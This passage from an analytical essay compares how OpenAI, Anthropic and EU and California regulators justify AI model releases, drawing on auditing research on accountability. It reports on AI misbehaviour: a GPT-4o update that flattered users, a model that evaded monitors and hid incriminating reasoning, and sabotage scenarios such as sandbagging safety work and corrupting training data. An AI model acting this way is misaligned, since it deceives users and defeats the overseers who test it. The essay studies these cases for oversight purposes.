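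The two sides therefore disagree about whether a week was enough, which is hard to judge from outside. Testers can complete every planned test without having time to investigate a strange result. But the team had prepared beforehand by doing "dry runs" and booking human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could start as soon as they had the model.

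The two former employees quoted in the report provide little direct evidence about the GPT-4o tests. William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work, but he had resigned in February, before the tests. Jan Leike, who had co-led a different safety team, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". As quoted, he was criticizing the company in general.

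Testing of GPT-4o also began before that single week. OpenAI told the OECD that its outside red-teamers, who had months with earlier snapshots of the model, came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages. Both accounts can be true, because the red-teamers attacked earlier versions and the week of tests came once the team had the model it planned to launch. OpenAI used the weaknesses they found to build new tests, but testing an earlier version can't reveal problems that later training introduces. Windows Central reports that testers had up to six months with GPT-4, an earlier model. That figure may include the kind of early red-teaming that GPT-4o also had, so it doesn't show that testing time fell from six months to a week.

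### What the tests could still change

The preparedness representative had realized in April that time would be short and had agreed on a "fallback plan" with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

This was a sensible precaution, since a bad result wouldn't force the leaders to cancel the launch. But it also suggests that they had already decided to launch some version of GPT-4o on the planned date. If so, the tests could change which version the public received, but probably not whether the launch went ahead.

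The testers almost certainly knew which answer was welcome, so they risked conforming to a known audience, like the participants in the 1989 experiment who expected a partner with known views. The "Medium" limit gave them some protection, because OpenAI had set it before anyone saw the results, but they still had to decide how hard to look for dangerous abilities. They also expected the model to pass. They may have been right, but a passing score doesn't prove it, because a dangerous model can get the same score as a harmless one if it is tested half-heartedly.

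The Safety Advisory Group knew in advance that it would have to advise the leadership, which is the timing that worked better in the experiments. But the preparedness team had warned the group that it would have limited time to analyse the results, and expecting to justify a recommendation helps little when there is no time to look for objections to it.

The employees who complained were objecting to the schedule, and no reported test result showed a specific danger that the leaders had to explain away. Nothing in the newspaper's account suggests that anyone had to write down why a week of testing was enough. OpenAI's public reasons came after the launch, when it had a decision to defend. Even then, it conceded some of the criticism. The representative said the team was "rethinking our whole way of doing it", and Held said the company would allow more time in future.

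### The update that flattered its users

A year later, OpenAI overruled a more specific concern. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), dated 2 May, adds detail to the account of the episode that the company had given earlier that week. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The updated GPT-4o complimented users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

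OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch. Its staff often test many small changes separately, then combine them into an update. This time, one of the changes rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

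The combined model then went through the usual review. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the ratings and habits of a small number of users who tried the new model with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. In-house experts spent time talking to the model, a step OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

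None of these experts explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

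Staff explained the failure in different ways. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, who blamed unintended effects of the system message, and Joanne Jang, head of model behaviour, who said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used user feedback. The 2 May account attributes the failure mostly to training and gaps in the review, and calls its explanation of the training problem an early assessment.

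### A feeling against favourable figures

OpenAI says it considered withholding the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call". The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results override the testers' subjective impressions.

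The AI newsletter Interconnects was more sympathetic. It estimated that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release, and noted that odd models are common and that relying on qualitative judgments "feels risky". This is a reasonable defence. OpenAI hasn't said how often testers felt just as uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If this happened often, a company that stopped each time would release very little. The right warning is easier to pick out afterwards, as with the Nimrod's hazard H73.

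However, the favourable figures were poor evidence against what the testers had noticed, because the A/B test measured whether people liked the model, and people often like a model that flatters them. Someone who had to write down why the figures outweighed the testers' concern might have realised this. Or they might have written "users prefer it" and gone ahead, since nobody had asked them to consider what the figures left out.

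The point at which the deciders became committed is less clear than in 2024. OpenAI describes the choice as open until the end, and no published account mentions a promised date or a party. But OpenAI runs A/B tests only once it believes a model may be an improvement, so the deciders had probably formed a favourable view before the users' ratings arrived and confirmed it.

The testers presumably also knew that their colleagues hoped to release the update, but some of them raised a concern anyway. The concern reached the people who made the decision, but OpenAI hasn't described any requirement that they answer it. The company hasn't named those people or published any reason they may have written down for setting the concern aside.

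The explanation it did publish came a week after the release and was unusually self-critical for a justification written after a decision. By then OpenAI had withdrawn the update, so it no longer had that position to protect. It promised several changes:

- Its reviewers would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and could block the launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality.
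- They would do so on the strength of qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".
- The company would add tests for sycophancy and give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
- In some cases, users could volunteer to try a model before its launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

These promises give a tester's objection more force, but they don't specify who has to reply to it or whether the reply has to be in writing.

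### Who has to write reasons

The Safety Advisory Group probably had no formal part in the April decision. OpenAI had issued version 2 of its Preparedness Framework nine days before the update's release. The framework covers new or updated models that could plausibly reach a threshold for severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The tracked dangers are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI had just moved persuasion out of the framework, and an update to a chatbot's personality would be unlikely to qualify on other grounds.

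For launches that the framework does cover, OpenAI asks for written material at most steps:

| Step | What OpenAI commits to writing |
|---|---|
| Staff test the model | A report of the results, with anything that affects how to interpret them |
| Staff assess the safeguards, if the model is dangerous enough to need them | A report on how well they work, the remaining risk and the limits of the information |
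| The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation | A rationale for the leadership, and a record of the group's decision and reasoning |
| The leadership approves or rejects it | No stated duty to give the group reasons |
| The board's safety committee oversees the decision | No stated duty to give reasons, but it can demand reports from the leadership |
| OpenAI publishes its findings on a major launch | Its reasoning for the deployment decision, sometimes shortened or with parts removed |

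The leadership can therefore reject the group's advice without telling the group why. The published reasoning comes closest to an explanation, but it only has to support the decision to deploy, and a company could omit that its own advisers had disagreed.

To delay a launch, the group must give a rationale, and OpenAI says it will strive to make its requests for further action "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That spares the company needless delays, but it also makes objecting more work than approving. Similarly, the online workers had more to do when they rejected the AI's figure, because they had to type in a correct one.

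The board committee is a further check, at least formally. OpenAI announced it in May 2024, the same month it launched GPT-4o. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) is sceptical, writing that the committee "supposedly" has the power to halt releases.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove the leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. That would strengthen the group, but it might not have changed either GPT-4o decision, because no published account says that the leadership rejected the group's advice. For the same reason, a rule requiring the leadership to explain any such rejection would not have applied in either case. In 2024 the group was short of time, and in 2025 the concern came from testers whose objections the framework didn't cover.

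### What changed in 2026

The *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to making the deciders explain themselves, because it commits OpenAI to recording why a model's risks are acceptable. But OpenAI doesn't specify who writes this justification or whether they must finish it before the decision. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform it "as available and appropriate", so it isn't clear that the writer must answer an objection from the group. OpenAI refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for who decides, so the leadership can still overrule the group.

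The new framework covers smaller disasters, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It also covers harmful manipulation, though its examples are mostly influence operations and election interference. OpenAI thinks it may be best to deal with these risks by monitoring models after release, and describes its approach as exploratory. Whether OpenAI would block another update like the 2025 one might therefore still depend on the promises it made at the time about blocking launches.

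The Preparedness Framework had not changed by the start of September 2026. When OpenAI (2026) announced the newer document in May, it called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework. But on 1 September it still assessed its Astra model under the existing thresholds, and *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 version.

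It's also unclear who now prepares the evidence for the advisory group. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July and divided the work by subject among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, but said that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. If no single team combines the evidence from these areas, the advisory group may have to do more of that itself.

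OpenAI was more cautious with Astra than with GPT-4o. It had concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities at first. But in the same post, OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient for release while a new wave of red-teaming was still under way. It released the model two days later. A serious finding in those last days would have forced OpenAI to retract a public statement, which is harder than changing a private opinion.

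OpenAI did publish some unwelcome results with the launch. Its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try.

OpenAI has also started to ask for evidence earlier. It now requires an alignment evaluation that can block a model such as Astra before OpenAI's own staff use it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any large training run that rewards a model for its answers. The company was still writing the framework to put this into practice.

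One of OpenAI's August rules addresses the problem the GPT-4o testers had. When automated monitoring raises a top-priority alert about a model in training or testing, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If a similar rule with a longer deadline had applied to releases, OpenAI would have held the April 2025 update until somebody could explain what had felt off to the testers.

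## Written risk reports before release: Anthropic's policy and the EU and California rules

OpenAI writes most of its safety reasoning for particular launches. Anthropic used to do the same, but in February 2026 it moved its main written safety argument into Risk Reports, which it publishes on a separate schedule from its models. The public can therefore start using a model before Anthropic publishes the report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. European and Californian rules require a document for each major release, but nobody in government has to approve it first.

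### When a Risk Report is due

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary policy for catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company had released by a cutoff date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers models that only Anthropic's staff use, if they could pose significantly greater risks than earlier models by automating research or by pursuing goals that nobody intended.

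Anthropic has to explain the risks of some models sooner. When it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has publicly assessed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. The policy links this analysis to the release but doesn't require the analysis to come first. For a significantly riskier model in internal use, Anthropic has 30 days after it recognises the risk, so employees may work with the model for weeks before the analysis appears.

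Other releases require neither document. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the technical description released with the model in July, Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. It had already assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, and it found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. The next Risk Report came out three weeks later. Exempting such releases saves staff from rewriting the same argument for every similar model, which would probably encourage them to copy and paste. But the exemption depends on the new model really being similar, and Anthropic decides that too.

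In a Risk Report, Anthropic has to describe the dangers it considered, its test results and its safeguards. It then estimates the remaining risk and explains whether, and why, the benefits justify it. It also has to review any decision since the last report to start using a risky model internally, explaining how it made the decision and whether it still seems reasonable. Staff who know the policy can expect this later review when they make the decision, so their accountability is pre-decisional, but they write the justification afterwards, when they have a decision to defend.

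### Who approves a report and who checks it

Anthropic's experts draft the report and ask colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for development and release.

They have to send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after they approve it. The Trust is a group of outside trustees who help choose the company's directors. They also send the internal criticism of the report. Sending the criticism is useful because a director who saw only the finished argument would know little more than QinetiQ did about the Nimrod.

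The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if it relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to dangers other companies are creating anyway. This exception makes sense because any company afraid of falling behind will find the argument tempting.

Outside review is compulsory only if at least one model in the report has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand a review of any Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they should have reasons to be candid.

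The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments therefore arrive after the chief executive has approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing outside reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this. The policy gives the Trust several ways to ask questions but no general power to stop a release.

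### Thresholds set in advance

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, defined levels of ability that would make a model more dangerous. For the levels that models were closest to reaching, it also specified the safeguards Anthropic would need. A model would reach one of these levels, AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely.

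When a model was notably more capable than the last fully tested model, staff had to write a Capability Report arguing that it was still far enough below the next threshold. If they couldn't show this, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. If the company then couldn't show that its safeguards were good enough, it would restrict the model's release and further development. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, but they had to share it with the board and the Trust "before moving forward".

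Setting a criterion in advance, such as a threshold, makes a bad result harder to explain away, but it also means everyone knows which result would be inconvenient. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the research organisation GovAI, describes this problem as one of the arguments for the new policy. Crossing a threshold could mean expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one. People who assessed models under the old policy therefore had a good idea of which result their employer would prefer.

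Anthropic had already made the old policy more flexible. The original 2023 version specified some tests in advance. In October 2024, the company replaced them with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from the thresholds, because fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too cautious. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because it had found that the shorter interval made teams test often but less thoroughly.

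Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the larger change in February. The thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the test results didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

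Anthropic also thought that one company might be unable to meet the requirements for future models alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that meeting the highest of RAND's security standards was "currently not possible". Governments had done less about AI safety than Anthropic had hoped. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace.

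The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the industry. It keeps the existing protections against chemical and biological weapons but drops the implied promise to pause whenever the company can't keep risks acceptable. Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model in some situations, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

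Williams and Freund worry that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have caused a scandal, they argue, whereas admitting to unacceptable risk in a report and justifying the release anyway will attract less attention. They also think other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. And they say Anthropic will be "grading its own homework", since it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its reports.

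They still came to view the change more favourably than they had at first. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and a footnote in the old policy had allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones. They would rather the company were honest about this. They also point out that no other leading developer gives such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

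The change gives report writers one less reason to play down a risk, because admitting that a model is dangerous no longer triggers a pause. But it also lets the company agree with everything in an alarming report and still release the model.

Anthropic still has thresholds, but it revised the one for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. A model now crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes about twice as fast for reasons that probably include automation. In July, Anthropic added that it wouldn't count a case in which progress held steady or slowed, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company admits that the threshold has been hard to define, and the changes may well be honest attempts to clarify it. But in changing the threshold, Anthropic also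 changes when outside review of its work becomes compulsory. The board must approve such changes, in consultation with the Trust.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, less than three weeks before replacing its old policy. The company had to decide whether the model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold.

A written argument existed before the decision. In the model's system card, Anthropic says three specialist teams tested the model and summarised their findings in a report. A separate group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, then criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer received both the report and the criticism before they decided. This process is close to what the experiments on accountability support, since the report's writers knew that colleagues whose job was to find faults would read it, though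 they probably also knew that the company hoped to release the model.

The automated tests did little to show whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Anthropic had set scores below which it could easily rule this out, and the model had roughly reached them. On one test, an experimental set of supporting software more than doubled the model's performance. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on people's impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks, and on a survey of 16 employees. It concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold.

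Five days after the release, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had foreseen this problem when it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, and promised then to write a report on the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model itself, for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

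This promise made the decision about the threshold less important, because Anthropic did much of what crossing the threshold would have required without declaring that Opus 4.6 had crossed it. If the model had crossed AI R&D-4, the old policy would have required a level of security that Anthropic already had in place, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. The sabotage report was meant to meet the standard for that case.

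Anthropic didn't publish the sabotage report until 10 February, though. According to the system card, the company had "prepared" the report by the launch, but the card doesn't list it among the documents the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer used to make their decision, so it's unclear how much the report influenced the release.

In the system card, Anthropic also admits that staff used Opus 4.6 itself, "under time pressure", to fix problems with the tests and analyse the results. This would have given a misaligned model a chance to interfere with its own assessment. Anthropic thought this probably wasn't a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but warned that teams in a hurry might accept code changes they didn't fully understand.

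In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the release but thought the system for making such decisions had "broken down", because the formal tests no longer revealed much and Anthropic had based its decision on an employee survey. He added that every other company's system was worse.

### How Anthropic used its staff survey

The system card reported that none of the 16 employees believed Opus 4.6 could fully automate an entry-level research job, even with the improvements in supporting software expected soon. However, the employees' first answers were not unanimous.

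*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, examines the survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its supporting software. Five of the 16 employees didn't choose the most reassuring answer, which Anthropic disclosed in its system card. Anthropic sent follow-up messages only to those five. It reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection.

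Some of the five probably had misunderstood the question. Employees who gave reassuring answers may have misunderstood it too, but nobody followed up with them. Checking only the alarming answers can only reduce their number. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard to change their minds, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR objected that Anthropic therefore couldn't say that no participant believed the model had met the threshold, and expected the company to correct this in the Risk Report.

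The answer options were also very broad. The most reassuring was "Unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance of less than 50%. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could do the job, they would all have chosen "Unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model had crossed the threshold. A 40% chance would be far too high to support the conclusion in Anthropic's Risk Report that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

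METR thought the wording might also have encouraged reassuring answers. The survey began with a statement that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Employees could easily guess which answer their colleagues expected. METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

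METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests of the model and on months of people using Opus 4.6 without any credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the original Risk Report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

### The sabotage report and its reviewers

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* considers eight ways Opus 4.6 might contribute to a catastrophe, such as doing safety research badly on purpose, hiding weaknesses in code, or corrupting the data used to train later models. It concludes that the overall risk is "very low but not negligible", partly because Anthropic's training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, the company's tests found no sign of any, and Opus 4.6 probably can't hide such goals from those tests.

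The report ends with a list of events that would cast doubt on whether its argument holds for later models. One is a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Another is the use of a new model in a risky setting where fewer than 25 technical staff can see what it does. Anthropic wrote these conditions before it knew how its next models would behave.

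METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic never gave even a rough idea of how much misaligned behaviour would be incompatible with its claim that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals. The review also raised concerns that the model might behave better when it detected that it was being tested, and that the main evidence about the limits of its abilities was again the staff survey.

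METR again agreed with the overall conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. So in both reviews, its agreement depended partly on evidence that nobody had when Anthropic released the model. Weeks without a major incident are a good outcome, but they don't show that the reasoning was sound on 5 February.

The reviews led to changes. On 3 March, almost a month after Opus 4.6 went on sale, METR received a revised version of the sabotage report and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match (METR, 2026).

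### What the EU and California require in writing

Two sets of rules now require companies to produce safety documents for each major release. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets developers show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. By signing the Code's safety chapter, developers of the most advanced models commit to writing a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the European market.

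In the report, the company must explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how it decided to go ahead and state whether outsiders contributed to the decision. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to recording the justification and the conditions, and this commitment closely follows the code.

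The company gives the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time it releases the model. If it needs longer, it can send an interim version and complete the report within 15 working days. Even the interim version must contain the justification, so the company can't wait until after the release to work out its reasons.

A company doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to read its risk reports before releasing a model. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise not to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, but they judge this themselves. The Commission's powers mostly apply after release. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate a model, require the company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

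California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to argue in this report that the risk is acceptable, so a company could comply by summarising its tests without explaining how it weighed the results.

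Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. No state official approves a release. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of the law.

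| | Anthropic's Risk Report | EU model report | California transparency report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the reasons exist before release? | Not always, because reports follow their own timetable | Yes | The risk assessment must, but not a justification for the release |
| Who reads them? | Anthropic's leaders, board, Trust and staff, and the public with some parts removed | The AI Office, and in some cases the public in summary | The public |
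| Can a reader refuse the release? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can, and the board and the Trust can withhold approval of reports that rely heavily on marginal risk | Not in advance, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model later | No |

Williams and Freund think the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports is broadly consistent with the EU reports and California's quarterly summaries. But Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a separate document explaining how they meet their legal duties. Anthropic says it wants its main policy to focus on the measures that matter most for catastrophic risk rather than grow with every new regulation.

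### Careful or defensive writing

No study seems to have examined whether publication or the threat of penalties changes how AI companies write about risk. The accountability experiments suggest reasons to expect either effect.

The public includes customers, critics, investors and rival companies, who want to hear different things. Undecided writers who expect all of them as readers may look for objections from every side, as the students in the 1989 experiment did when they didn't know their partner's views. But people writing a release document usually know that their employer hopes to release the model. If it later causes harm, they may also have to explain themselves to a court or regulator that already suspects them. Managers in a similar position, insecure in their jobs and facing a sceptical board, kept putting money into failing projects.

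California can punish a false statement about risk, but the ban doesn't cover vague reports. A careful lawyer might delete an engineer's estimate of the chance of a disaster, even though readers would find it the most useful part. The good-faith exception makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The EU report goes mainly to a regulator, so companies can be more open in it about commercial secrets, but that regulator can also fine them.

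Anthropic's reports are some evidence against the idea that companies only defend what they have already said. The company published its second regular Risk Report in August 2026. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic disclosed an 11-month gap in its protections and downgraded its verdict from February. The company also reported concerns about a model it hadn't released, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk, and another on limitations, including the possibility that the models have stronger covert abilities than the company believes.

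These disclosures don't show that the threat of penalties made anyone more honest. Anthropic's voluntary policy already required it to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in its previous report. The regular timetable may also have helped, because staff who write a new report every few months have to reach a new verdict each time and can correct the last one without reversing a release. Readers also see only what a company chose to disclose or what someone else discovered, so they can't tell from a few frank admissions how much it left out.

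## Outside auditors: from company accounts to AI developers

Readers of an AI company's risk report have to trust the company's choice of what to disclose. Investors face the same difficulty with company accounts, so listed companies have to hire an outside auditor to check the accounts and sign an opinion on whether they give a fair picture. Researchers have run experiments on auditing for decades, often with professional auditors. These experiments are closer to an AI safety sign-off than most laboratory research on accountability is.

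### Four strengths of accountability

DeZoort, Harrison and Taylor (2006), in *Accountability and auditors' materiality judgments*, asked auditors to judge materiality, meaning how large an error in the accounts must be before it could mislead someone who relies on them. An auditor who sets a low threshold has to check more. One group answered anonymously, a second expected somebody to review its judgments, a third had to justify them, and a fourth expected feedback.

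Auditors who had to justify their judgments or expected feedback set more cautious thresholds than the other two groups, and their thresholds varied less. They also put more effort into the task. Expecting only a review seems to have had little effect.

A company's accounts have no correct threshold to check against, so the experiment can't show that the cautious auditors judged better. They may only have become more careful, like the scolded intelligence analysts that Tetlock and Mellers imagined. The smaller differences between auditors are more encouraging, since an investor wouldn't want the threshold to depend on which auditor the company hired. But auditors can also agree because they all picked the threshold that is easiest to defend.

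### Leaning towards an answer

Auditors can start to favour an answer well before they give it. In *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons*, Russo, Meloy and Wilks (2000) studied how people interpret new information while they are still choosing between two options. They tested auditors and salespeople on decisions from their own work and on unrelated decisions.

In this kind of experiment, people typically read facts about the two options one at a time. After each fact, they say which option is ahead and rate which one the fact supports. Other people, who have nothing to decide, rate the same facts and so provide a neutral score:

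distortion = rating − neutral rating, counted as positive if the difference favours the option in the lead

Suppose people rate a fact from 1 (strongly supports option A) to 9 (strongly supports option B), and the neutral score is 5. A rating of 6 is a distortion of +1 if the person already leans towards B, and −1 if they lean towards A.

Auditors and salespeople both distorted information substantially, and almost as much in professional decisions as in others, but auditors did so significantly less than salespeople. Russo and colleagues also held some participants accountable in a way that resembled a supervisor's review. INFORMS's *ACCOUNTABILITY KEEPS DECISIONS MORE HONEST –SOMETIMES– SAYS STUDY OF TWO PROFESSIONS* (2000), a press release from the journal's publisher, quotes Russo as saying that this reduced distortion only among salespeople, "and even then to a limited extent". The auditors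 seemed to behave as if someone always held them accountable. This could also explain why the airline pilots' performance didn't change when experimenters made them answer for it.

People also seem unaware that they are distorting information. *Predecisional distortion of information by auditors and salespersons* (2000) warns that they end up fully convinced they chose well, and that a supervisor who knows less about the case may not notice the distortion either.

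Moving the justification to before the decision may not fix safety reviews, because reviewers can become committed before they formally decide. A deployment reviewer who reads three reassuring test results may already lean towards approval when she opens the fourth, and find it more reassuring than it is. If she then writes down her reasons before signing, she may defend that leaning much as she would have defended a decision.

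*The distortion of information during decisions* (Russo, Medvec and Meloy, 1996) makes the problem look worse, because it found more distortion before a choice than after it. This held both for people given a reason to prefer one option at the start and for people who developed a preference along the way. The distortion measured after the choice came from people reconciling themselves to what they had chosen, which may be milder than defending it to a critic. The result therefore doesn't contradict the 1989 experiment, but it shows that people who haven't yet decided aren't necessarily open-minded.

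A reviewer usually evaluates one model rather than choosing between two. *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option* (Bond, Carlson and colleagues, 2007) found that people in that situation form an early impression of the option and then distort later information to fit it. The order of the documents in a safety file may therefore influence the verdict, and the company seeking approval usually chooses that order.

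Sometimes an auditor's early impression comes from a supervisor. *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review* (Wilks, 2002) examined this after supervisors at audit firms had begun to review audits still under way, which meant that junior staff learned their views earlier. In the experiment, auditors judged whether a company could stay in business. Some learned the view of the partner in charge before evaluating the evidence, and others learned it afterwards. Those who learned it beforehand interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured the partner's view.

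Professionals with evidence in front of them showed the same conformity here as Tetlock's students did towards a partner whose views they knew. A manager who joins a safety review early can catch mistakes in time to fix them, but she can also ruin the review by saying what she thinks, because the reviewers may conform to her view.

### The second partner and the inspector

Audit firms also have someone else review the auditor's reasons. In the United States, a second partner who didn't work on the audit must approve the firm's opinion on a listed company before the firm can issue it. A regulator's inspectors may later select that audit and go through the files.

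The second partner's review comes at the most useful moment, because the client can still correct its accounts and investors haven't yet relied on them. But she works to the same deadline as her colleagues and belongs to the same firm, which wants to keep the client. She also starts after they have reached a conclusion, and works from files they prepared. If they misread the evidence without noticing, those files may not show it.

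An inspector is too late to stop the opinion, but she can compare many audits, find mistakes shared across the firm, make the firm change its methods and establish who was responsible. She also has no launch date or year-end to meet. *Do auditors' perceptions of materiality change in response to approaching deadlines?*, a dissertation, suggests that deadlines affect auditors' judgement. Auditors considered the errors they found less serious when they were under high deadline pressure that they had caused themselves. Auditors who were to blame for the pressure were also willing to test fewer items and accept more errors among them. After the deadline, auditors judged errors to be more serious, although they still had reasons to give the client a clean opinion.

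Hindsight is another problem for reviewers. *Debiasing the Outcome Effect* (2002) describes jurors in a lawsuit who hear that an auditor missed a fraud. Knowing the outcome makes people judge the auditor more harshly, even if the auditor's decision was reasonable given what they knew at the time. Routine inspections partly avoid this bias because they also cover audits that never led to a scandal. An investigation that begins with a disaster can't avoid it, as the Nimrod inquiry showed.

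### METR inside Anthropic

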